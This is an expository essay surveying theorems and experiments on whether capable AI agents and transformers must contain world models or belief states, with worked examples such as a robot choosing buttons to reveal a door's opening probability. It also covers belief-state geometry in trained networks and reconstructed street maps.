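In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator makes some observations and stores a memory of them before it learns which of many games it has to play. If it plays every game optimally and its memory contains no more information than it needs, the memory is equivalent to a belief state, a probability distribution over the environment's hidden states given the regulator's observations.

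For example, suppose the chance of frost is 30 per cent given one set of observations and 40 per cent given another. In one of the games, heating the greenhouse is worth the price only if the chance exceeds 35 per cent. The right decision differs between the two cases, so the memory must differ too. If two sets of observations lead to the same probabilities, the regulator doesn't need to tell them apart in any game, and a minimal memory treats them alike. This conclusion resembles the one from Blackwell's theorem, but it requires the additional assumption that memory is minimal, which is reasonable if storing information takes significant resources.

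Later in 2021, Wentworth proposed a wider programme to find out what sort of thing a goal or a world model is, for instance whether a goal is always a single utility function. As LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* explains, a selection theorem need only prove that agents without a particular structure do worse. It doesn't have to mention the selection itself, which could come from evolution, machine learning or the market. One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers, which is to bet so as to maximize the expected logarithm of one's wealth. A gambler who always follows it will almost certainly end up richer, in the long run, than one who follows an essentially different rule. We should therefore expect the most successful gamblers to bet as if they cared about the logarithm of their wealth.

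Wentworth expected many partial results, which might eventually merge into a few fundamental theorems of agency. A couple of years later, one reviewer had seen little research on selection theorems and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage. Many of the twenty posts LessWrong lists on the subject propose or explain theorems instead of proving new ones, and two explain a 2024 paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Machine learning researchers have since proved the most detailed theorems about world models.

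### Recovering a probability from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. The setup includes no rewards.

The agent receives goals instead. A basic goal is to reach one of certain states, or to take a certain action in one of those states, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, and a full goal can consist of several alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

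The agent's policy chooses one definite action for each goal and each history of states and actions. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. For example, if the best possible policy succeeds with probability 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.54.

From these assumptions, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an approximate value for every transition probability in the environment. Their proof uses goals designed for the purpose. Suppose that a heavy door opens with probability *P* when a robot pushes it, and that we want to find *P* by watching the robot's choices. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

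- press the red button, then push the door *N* times and have it open at most *k* times;
- press the green button, then push the door *N* times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. All it can do after pressing a button is return to the door and push again, so its only real decision is which button to press. With *P* = 0.3 and *N* = 10, its chances are as follows:

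| *k* | Door opens at most *k* times | Door opens more than *k* times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | green |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | green |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

The best robot switches from green to red at *k* = 3, and 3/10 is the right value of *P*. Someone who doesn't know *P* can find the switching point by giving the robot the same goal with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, noting only which button it presses. The estimate is rough, because the best robot would also switch at 3 if *P* were anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.35, but more pushes make it more precise.

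An imperfect robot can press the wrong button only when the two buttons have similar chances of success. If δ is 0.1 and *k* is 2, the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.9 × 0.62, or about 0.56. Pressing red succeeds with probability only 0.38, so even this robot has to press green.

### The error bound

The general bound comes from the same reasoning. Let *k** be the switching point and *X* the number of times the door opens. The robot chose "at most *k**" when *k* was *k**, and "at least *k**" when *k* was one lower. Each choice had at least 1 − δ times the success probability of the better option, so P(*X* ≤ *k**) and P(*X* ≥ *k**) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

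By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity is *t* or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + *t*²), and likewise below it. So *k** can't be more than 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean of *X*. *X* has mean *NP* and standard deviation √(*NP*(1 − *P*)). Dividing by *N* gives the largest possible error in the estimate *k**/*N*.

Each push accounts for two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and pressing the button adds one more. The depth is therefore *n* = 2*N* + 1, and the bound becomes

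error ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.097 for goals of depth 51, which involve 25 pushes. At depth 501, with 250 pushes, it is at most 0.031. Richens and colleagues also prove a tighter estimate for small δ and large *n*, in which the error shrinks roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

An agent with any guaranteed competence at very long tasks, however low, must have accurate information about the environment. If δ is 0.9, for example, the agent need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet at depth 501 the error is still at most 0.092.

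Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.001, the bound at depth 501 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.002, twice *P*. The agent may be unable to distinguish an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that never happens. This matters for safety because people might hope to extract an agent's world model and use it to look for dangers.

The theorem differs from older results that attribute beliefs to agents. Leonard Savage's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assumes consistent choices, but it also derives the agent's probabilities from them. Those probabilities may be unrelated to the real world. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds at these goals, not that its choices are consistent, and success depends on how often the door really opens.

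### Immediate goals and causes

An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. Suppose pushing the door opens it with probability 0.3 and kicking it with probability 0.2. If the robot's goal is for the door to be open at the next step, the best policy is to push. Pushing would also be best if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.01 and 0, so the choice shows which action is more likely to work but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for every immediate goal puts no limits on any single transition probability. The constant greenhouse regulator doesn't contradict their theorem for a similar reason, since it has only one task and never needs to plan ahead.

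*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is about agents that have to cope with changes in the environment rather than with new goals. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

Coping with changes to the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose an agent can see the air pressure and the needle of a barometer. In a fixed environment, it can plan well if it knows how likely each combination of pressure and needle position is after each action. Those probabilities don't determine whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. If someone holds the needle still, only an agent that knows the direction of causation can predict that the pressure will keep changing. Richens and colleagues suggest that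 abilities might form a hierarchy based on how much causal knowledge each requires.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem requires a policy without randomness in an environment without hidden states, and most real agents meet neither condition. Cifuentes (2026) removes both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but with some tradeoffs.

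For agents that randomize, the result requires a failure rate below 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin to choose a button succeeds half the time whatever *k* and *P* are, because one of the two alternatives always comes true. It therefore achieves at least half the best possible success rate on all these goals, yet its choices give no information about the door. An agent with a failure rate below 1/2 has to favour the better button whenever the difference between the two is large, so an observer can estimate *P* from the value of *k* at which its preference changes. With *P* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 250 pushes, Cifuentes's bound on the error is 0.043, compared with 0.031 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

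The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it covers an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent. The theorem still holds there because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door *N* times, perhaps without ever knowing that it was at the door. The only decision that matters is still the choice of button, which depends on *P*. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in such an environment wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. The result therefore leaves open what an agent with limited senses must know to achieve goals whose completion it can recognize.

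Cifuentes also proves a version with much simpler goals. The original goals are complicated when written out in full, because "opens three times in ten pushes" covers 120 orders of events. Each simpler goal offers just two sequences, such as one push on which the door opens, or several in a row on which it stays shut. With *P* = 0.3, the chance that the door opens on a single push is 0.3. The chance that it stays shut three times running is 0.7³ = 0.343, and for four times it is 0.7⁴ = 0.240. An optimal robot therefore chooses three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. These two choices show that *P* lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. As the sequences get longer, the error shrinks roughly as log *n*/*n*, faster than 1/√*n*.

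### Average performance

The guarantee in these theorems has to hold for every goal up to a certain depth. Real agents do well at most tasks and fail completely at some, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bounds useless. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average over a set of test goals, and also allows random policies.

Nayebi treats each goal as a bet on an event with probability *p*. Let *m* be the distance between *p* and 1/2, and let *w* be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. As a fraction of the best possible success rate, the agent's regret is

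regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

If *p* is 0.9, an agent with regret 0.1 can make the worse bet 11 per cent of the time. If *p* is 0.55, the same regret allows it to make the worse bet 55 per cent of the time. Low regret therefore proves that the agent can recognize the better bet in clear cases, but not that it can do so in close ones.

Averaging makes the assumption more realistic but weakens the conclusion. In Nayebi's theorem for visible states, the bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as 1/√*n* and another that is always larger than the average regret. Deeper goals can't remove the second part unless the regret also falls.

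A robot can also have a low average regret without knowing where any of its actions lead. Suppose that an environment has 1,000 states and each action always leads to one particular state, so that for every action, 999 of the possible transitions never happen. A robot that always bets that a transition will be rare is right about those 999 and wrong about the remaining one, so its average regret is about 0.001. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a model that gives every transition probability 0 also has an average error of 0.001. But an average regret of 1 per cent guarantees very little in an environment of this size. The strength of the guarantee depends on which transitions the average includes and how much weight each one gets.

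### Bets and memory when states are hidden

For environments with hidden states, Nayebi uses bets about what the agent will observe after a given series of actions, which avoids the odd feature of Cifuentes's goals. Nayebi also assumes that a fair share of the events are likely and a fair share are unlikely, so an agent can't do well by always betting the same way.

Even perfect betting does not reveal the agent's probabilities here. An agent that bets on an event might give it a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, since betting on it is right in both cases. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities after a certain history differ but the best bets are the same for every possible test, so no one could recover the probabilities from the bets.

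The remedy is to vary the alternative. The agent chooses between winning if the event happens and winning a lottery with a known probability, say 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. The point at which it starts to prefer the lottery reveals the probability it needs to have for the event. If *K* lotteries divide the range evenly and *r* is the average regret, the average squared error of the estimate is at most

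2*r* + 1/(4*K*²)

With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret, and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01. With only one lottery, the bound is 0.5 even for an agent with no regret, which is no better than guessing 0.5 every time.

Nayebi's memory theorem holds without the lotteries. Suppose a robot is in front of a door that looks the same whether or not someone has unlocked it. If the robot saw someone turn the key, the door will open with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way on whether the door will open. However it divides its bets, its regret over the two cases averages 0.44. Any robot with lower average regret must have kept a record of whether the key was turned.

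The record needs to cover only what the tests make relevant. If no bet depends on the colour of the key, a robot can forget the colour and still perform perfectly. Nayebi accepts this and describes the necessary structure as relative to the set of tasks.

The memory theorem also implies that if the correct bet reverses when the situation changes, for instance from safe to dangerous, the agent must remember which situation it is in. Nayebi compares the variables that store this information to functional aspects of emotion. But the same mathematics applies to any hidden fact that reverses a bet, such as whether a door is locked, so it offers no special support for a theory of emotion.

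Another result concerns two agents that face the same tests. If both agents' regret approaches zero and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories must distinguish exactly the same sets of histories, so each memory is a relabelled version of the other. This might explain the similarities that researchers have found between separately trained networks, but the result depends heavily on the assumption of minimal memory. If two robots both remembered the key but only one also remembered its colour, they would bet equally well even though their memories distinguished different sets of histories. The theorem also allows any relabelling, so it does not imply that the memories have a similar geometry.

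### Agents that have to work out where they are

Forgetting can also make an agent fail when it moves between environments. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that face several environments and aren't told which one they are in. In one example, an agent walks along a corridor to a fork, where it has to go up or down. The up and down controls are normal in some episodes and reversed in others, but the fork looks the same in both cases.

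If an agent does nearly as well as possible in both environments, its memory at the fork must usually differ between them. Suppose that it always reaches the fork at step 5, that rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step, and that the right action there is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one. If the agent's total expected reward is within 0.03 of the best possible, the chance that it takes the wrong action is at most

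0.03 / (0.9⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

The agent's action depends only on its goal and its memory. Someone who knew the goal and could inspect the memory could therefore predict the agent's likely action, and from that guess the environment correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

The condition is stricter than it looks, because "the best possible" means the best an agent could do if it knew the environment from the start. If nothing in the corridor gives a clue about the controls, an agent arriving at the fork for the first time can't have different memories in the two cases. The theorem then implies that no agent can get close enough to the best possible. So it applies only where agents can learn what they need to know, without losing much performance, before they have to act on it.

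Yamin and colleagues also give conditions under which someone could decode transition probabilities from the agent's memory. They add test goals whose values equal predictions about the next step, and assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate those values. For example, a test goal might give a reward of 1 if the next state is the upper path and 0 otherwise, so its value is the probability of moving up. The theorem bounds the accumulated error when the test goals match the predictions only approximately. However, competence at ordinary goals doesn't guarantee this kind of memory.

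### Whether the conclusion is built into the goals

A similar objection applies to the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Whether the door will open more than *k* times in *N* pushes is really a question about *P*. If "competent" means able to answer all such questions, it is no surprise that competent agents have information about *P*. That would protect the theorem by choosing a definition of competence to suit it. Cifuentes acknowledges that these goals depend on the environment only through that one probability, and the agent that wanders about without knowing where it is shows that they require little else.

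The best reply is that Richens and colleagues assumed the agent can handle every goal up to a certain depth, and the goals about frequencies are a small part of that class. An agent that failed them would have a gap in its abilities, so it would be odd to call it general. The goals also don't have to involve counting, since Cifuentes's goals about unbroken runs of success or failure work just as well.

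Ordinary choices can have the same effect. Suppose the maintenance robot can repair the machine with probability 0.7. If its chance of finding an engineer is 0.6, it should attempt the repair, and if the chance is 0.8, it should look for the engineer. If the robot chooses well between the repair and many alternatives, some slightly more promising and some slightly less, its choices reveal the probability that the repair will work. The proof requires many close decisions, and a wide enough range of tasks will provide them.

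This reply works well only if the tasks people give agents include enough close decisions, and nobody has shown that they do. If one option is nearly always much better than the other, an agent can perform very well with a rough estimate of the probabilities. The theorems then imply only that an agent has the information it needs to do its tasks well, which most people would have expected anyway.

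The goals are also unusual because they force the agent to commit to a choice before it can experiment. A robot that could push the door fifty times before choosing a button would need no prior information about *P*, only the ability to count. Many practical tasks allow this kind of trial and error. The theorem is most relevant to tasks that don't, such as those where a failed attempt would be fatal.

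In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could emerge from direct connections between perception and action, without an internal model. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that general agents can't be built this way. It counts against the strongest version of Brooks's view, in which agents could handle long tasks of every kind without learning how the environment responds. But it doesn't rule out robots that react to what is in front of them, because their goals are mostly immediate and they can keep checking the world as they go.

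The novel part of the theorem is therefore quantitative. An informed person would have guessed that planning requires knowledge, but not that the necessary accuracy grows with the square root of the depth, or that even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information if its tasks are long enough. Because these claims are about well-defined quantities, they are easier to test than the general idea that intelligent agents model the world.

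### Encoding a model and using one

Even if a real agent satisfies all the assumptions, it may not contain a world model the way a weather service's computer contains a model of the atmosphere. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the information, not that the agent uses it for planning.

An observer can recover *P* from the behavior of an agent that never uses it. Suppose someone uses a world model to work out the best action for every goal and every history up to some length, writes the answers in an enormous table and destroys her calculations. An agent that just looks up its next action in the table will perform perfectly, and an observer can still recover *P* by finding the value of *k* at which the entry changes from green to red. But no entry contains *P*, and the agent never calculates anything with it.

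No real network could store such a table for long tasks, since the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A network of limited size has to compress the answers, and an obvious way is to learn the transition probabilities and plan with them. This is a good reason to expect a usable model, but the argument relies on an extra premise about limited storage, much as Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem does. It also doesn't rule out other forms of compression, such as a large collection of rules of thumb.

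Richens and colleagues argue that the world model must be present in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing an action, because these determine the policy. This is right across all goals taken together, but on any one goal the network needs only enough information to choose between red and green. Researchers who inspect the activations during a single task might therefore find a trace of that decision and nothing resembling *P*.

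An agent may also have an excellent model but plan badly with it, so that it fails the tests and the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's beliefs, even false ones, if its choices are nearly optimal according to those beliefs. For example, if the robot wrongly believes that the door opens half the time, it will switch buttons near *k* = *N*/2. This version of the theorem assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

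Changing the environment can tell the two kinds of agent apart. Suppose someone oils the hinges, so that the door now opens 80 per cent of the time, and lets the robot see this. A robot that plans with a model can update one number and immediately make better choices for every goal that involves the door. A robot that relies on a table, or on separate habits for separate goals, would have to relearn the entries or habits one by one.

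## World models and belief states in trained networks

Richens and colleagues tested their recovery procedure on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five next states. The agents learned from records of 500 to 10,000 random actions, with ten agents for each record length. Richens and colleagues then had each agent choose between goals and estimated the transition probabilities from those choices alone.

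### An environment with 20 states

They used simpler goals than those in their proof. Each goal was a choice between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures, like the ones Cifuentes later studied. If a door opens with probability 0.3, the best agent prefers two openings in a row to ten failures in a row, but prefers ten failures to three openings. The procedure takes the midpoint, 2.5, and finds the probability of opening, *P*, at which 2.5 openings and ten failures would be equally likely, which is about 0.28.

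The average error of the recovered probabilities depended on the agent's experience and on the depth of the goals:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues also calculated the greatest depth at which each agent kept its average failure rate to 4 per cent. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, as in the theorem's bound. The theorem did not guarantee this relationship, because every agent failed completely at some goals.

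An agent can fail at such goals and still know the environment well. Suppose it believes that the door opens with probability 0.25 when the true probability is 0.3. If it has to choose between 11 openings in a row and 50 failures in a row, it picks the failures, although the openings are about 100 times as likely. Its failure rate on this goal is 99 per cent. But even the better option has only about a 2 in a million chance of success, so nobody could discover the mistake by letting the agent try.

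For any one agent, the error eventually stops falling as the goals get deeper. This is because Richens and colleagues built the agents to plan with an explicit model, which each agent estimated from its record. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps try each one about 100 times. If an outcome has probability 0.2, its observed frequency in 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average. With 20 tries the average error is 0.07, and with 5 it is 0.13. These numbers are close to the errors at depth 600, so the procedure must have recovered the agents' own models almost perfectly, and the remaining error was in those models.

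This also makes the square root less impressive. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. If the depth an agent can handle grows roughly in proportion to its experience, a statistician would have expected the same curve without knowing the theorem.

The experiment therefore shows that the procedure works on agents that violate the theorem's strict assumption, at least when someone can list all the states. It can't show that training creates a world model in an agent that doesn't start with the machinery for one. The theorem and the data appeared in the same paper, and applying the procedure outside the theorem's assumptions was a modest extrapolation that worked. Nayebi's 2026 theorem about average regret explains this kind of success after the fact, but it doesn't depend on these measurements, so they still give it a little support by the standard of use-novelty.

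### Agents trained without a model

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether training creates a world model. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how good each action is without explicitly learning which state it leads to. For each goal, state and action, the agent has a Q-value, which is the total reward it expects after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less.

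Q-values contain information about where actions lead. Suppose that, for some goal, an open door is worth 10 and a shut door 4, and the Q-value of pushing is 5.8. If these numbers are consistent, 5.8 is the average of 10 and 4, weighted by the probability *P* that the door opens:

*P* = (5.8 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.3

If the door could also end up ajar, this equation alone would not determine the probabilities. A second goal, with different values for the three outcomes, would supply another equation. Letcher and colleagues proved that when actions have uncertain results and the number of states is finite, having as many goals as states is enough for almost any choice of rewards. When every action has a definite result, one goal is usually enough.

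Their main test was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained agents on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip, and then fitted a model of the arm's movements to the finished Q-values. The Q-values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect, but the model's error was only 0.00012. A model that predicted no movement might also score well, because an arm like this probably moves very little in one time step. But that model would be useless for planning, whereas policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal for new goals, including reaching a certain speed of rotation, even though the original goals had involved only positions.

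Some of this result might come from the fitting method. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on positions and another on speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can learn similar models, but the shared errors could also come from the fitting method. In Reacher, however, better agents yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across networks of different sizes, and the fitting method alone would not explain that.

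The theorems for environments like Reacher require infinitely many goals that cover all the arm's possible states, so they did not predict the success with four goals. Someone who knew how these agents learn would have expected part of it, because training adjusts the Q-values to fit the real consequences of actions. The extraction also needs the Q-values and the rewards, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices.

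Nobody seems to have recovered a world model from the choices of a language-model agent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that follow instructions in ordinary language and need to know only about the actions feasible in each state. But the experiment prompts a language model directly for predictions of what will happen when a robot arm moves coloured blocks, and a planner then uses those predictions. With three blocks, the planner found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average if it considered only feasible actions, and found none in four simulations if it considered every action. The method may be useful in robotics, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem because it doesn't infer anything from an agent's policy.

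A direct test would take a lot of work. Even the environment with 20 states has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and testing each one requires a series of choices. For an agent that browses the web or writes software, nobody has a list of the states.

### Computing a network's beliefs in advance

The most striking prediction about the inside of trained networks concerns networks that only predict. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol, or token, at each step.

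One of their examples repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit" forever. An observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence starts gives each of the three positions probability 1/3. Suppose the first two digits are 1 and then 0. Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, or the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed. These explanations are equally likely, so the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it was at the start. But at the start, the next two digits are both 0 with probability 1/6, whereas after 1 and 0 this is impossible. An observer who remembered only the probabilities for the next digit would lose that information.

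A belief state keeps it. If η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and *T*ₓ is a matrix giving the probability that each state emits token *x* and moves to each other state, then seeing *x* changes the belief to

η′ = η*T*ₓ / (sum of the entries of η*T*ₓ)

Shai and colleagues' main example, Mess3, is a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Every belief about which state the process is in is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point according to a different rule, and the points that all possible sequences can reach form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales. Researchers can compute this fractal from the process without training a network.

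Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3. For each input, they recorded the 64 activations in its last layer as a vector *a*, and used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and vector *c* that best fitted

belief state ≈ *Wa* + *c*

The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each input was paired with the wrong one, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal therefore wasn't an artefact of having 64 numbers to fit.

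Even so, the fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. In Mess3, a linear map converts each belief state into next-token probabilities, and another converts them back. A network that predicts the next token well has to compute those probabilities, so someone with no theory of belief states could have plotted them and seen much the same fractal.

Their other main example can distinguish between the two explanations. It is a process that emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between belief states in its activations matched the theoretical distances with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-digit probabilities.

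Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all the layers to find this arrangement, because no single layer contained it. The theory gives a reason for this, since the last layer needs only the probabilities for the next digit, but it doesn't specify which layers to measure. It also doesn't imply that a linear map should work. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly without arranging its belief states linearly, so it is an empirical finding that training leads to a linear arrangement.

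### A theory of prediction

The theory behind these experiments is computational mechanics, which was originally developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It is a theory of prediction rather than agency, since it doesn't require goals, preferences or decisions. In 2001 Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved a result implying that a network that reads tokens one at a time and predicts each as well as possible must retain everything about the past that helps predict the entire future.

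Transformers did not exist in 2001, so the 2024 experiments tested a prediction that was novel in time as well as in use. Shai and colleagues had to add the assumptions that the result carries over to transformers and that the arrangement is linear, but they could adjust almost nothing about the shape itself.

Most of the credit therefore belongs to computational mechanics, which researchers interested in AI safety applied in a new way. The finding provides no evidence about how agents choose, but it does support an idea that computational mechanics shares with theories of agency. Selection theorems also imply that a capable agent's memory must distinguish between belief states when its tasks depend on the difference.

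A transformer can't easily apply the updating formula one token at a time, because each of its layers processes the tokens in parallel. A later paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), adapts the theory to this limitation and accounts for details such as the networks' attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes. According to its statement of contributions, one author discovered the updating algorithm and several developed the mathematics. At least some of the theory therefore probably came after the observations, and that part would be accommodation rather than prediction.

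Another revision led to a sharper test. Shai and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that a network would need as many dimensions as the simplest version of the process has hidden states. Suppose five independent processes with three states each run side by side. Together they have 3⁵ = 243 combined states, and a belief about them takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Separate beliefs about the five processes take only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares these two possibilities and reports that the transformers converged to 10 dimensions, even when the parts depended on one another in a chain. The 2024 suggestion was wrong for these networks, but replacing it was progress in Lakatos's sense, because the new account specified a number that the experiment could have contradicted.

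*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) brings the theory closer to agency by considering two agents that respond to each other. It proves that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents are separate at one time, they remain separate after every update. Transformers trained to predict the whole interaction contained a separate, linearly readable belief state for each agent. But the transformers only predicted the interaction and made no decisions in it, so the experiment tests how a network represents agents rather than how it acts as one.

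### Belief states in language models

The theory is much harder to test on ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden process behind it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden process. A language model generated ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. Every 20 tokens on average, the direction switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these documents and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated.

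The best layer matched those beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control network, whose training text could jump from any direction to any other, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the match therefore came from recognizing the current direction, and only about 0.08 from having learned the ring. The arrangement of the eight directions inside the network was stronger evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction and looked for a ring in the averages. The true order fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the control networks.

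Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six pretrained language models without further training. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps recovered the belief states from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

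The high scores overstate the result, because activations from much simpler sequences, in which each letter depended on at most the one before, also scored surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes. The comparison with next-letter probabilities is more informative. For each process, the theory implies how much information a belief state contains beyond those probabilities. The activations' advantage over the probabilities closely matched the pattern of these amounts, with correlations mostly between 0.85 and 1. The activations had no advantage where the theory implied none, as in Mess3.

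Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activations that encoded the model's belief so that it encoded a different one. The model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but substituting a randomly chosen belief didn't have this effect. The belief seems to influence what the model predicts next, although the next-letter probabilities are part of the belief and might account for the whole effect. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

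This is the clearest prediction in the series, because the hypothesis dates from 2024 and most of the processes didn't exist until the study. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model often did no better than a method that looks only at the previous letter. Other researchers had already shown in 2025 that language models can predict such sequences, so some trace of the hidden states was likely. The theory deserves credit mainly for the size of the advantage in each process.

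The evidence from natural text is much weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, for triangles and similar shapes that might represent beliefs. In 5 of 13 candidates, a point's position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of the three randomly assembled controls passed this test, but if random groups passed as often as the candidates, all three would still fail with probability (8/13)³, or about 23 per cent. One candidate, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also scored highest when Levinson changed the activations to steer the text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The study also did not compute the expected shapes in advance, so even a confirmed case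 would support the theory less than the experiments with known processes do.

### Street maps and orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found networks that predict very well without recovering the structure behind their data. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The transformers almost always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually read the car's current intersection from the activations. But the transformers often treated two routes to the same intersection as if different roads led out of it. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the transformers' routes contained streets that don't exist, some in physically impossible positions. When they forced one transformer off its chosen route at about 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid trips fell from nearly all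 to about two thirds.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Reaching a destination is a single goal of depth 1, and the theorem's error bound, which has *n* − 1 in the denominator, gives no guarantee at that depth. A transformer that gets lost after a detour also isn't competent at a wide range of tasks. The theorem implies that an agent with a badly wrong map must fail at some longer goals, and the detours exposed failures of that general kind. Vafa's data are a year older than the theorem and weren't used to prove it, so they could in principle count as a use-novel success. But they add almost no support for it, since anyone would expect a driver with a bad map to get lost after a detour.

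Transformers recovered the map much better when they were trained on random walks through the city than on efficient routes. This fits the idea that a system learns as much about the world as its tasks require, because a random walk goes down streets that an efficient driver would avoid. We would also expect this result from ordinary statistics.

The street-map results are a more serious reason for caution about belief states. Computational mechanics describes optimal prediction, but a network can predict almost optimally on average and still handle rare sequences badly. Vafa's probe also found the car's location in networks whose map was incoherent. Finding the right belief in a network's activations therefore doesn't establish that the network will update it correctly in unfamiliar situations. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether their transformers contain a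 mechanism for updating beliefs.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted future positions very accurately, then trained it further to output the forces between the bodies. Its outputs didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best described them made no physical sense and varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

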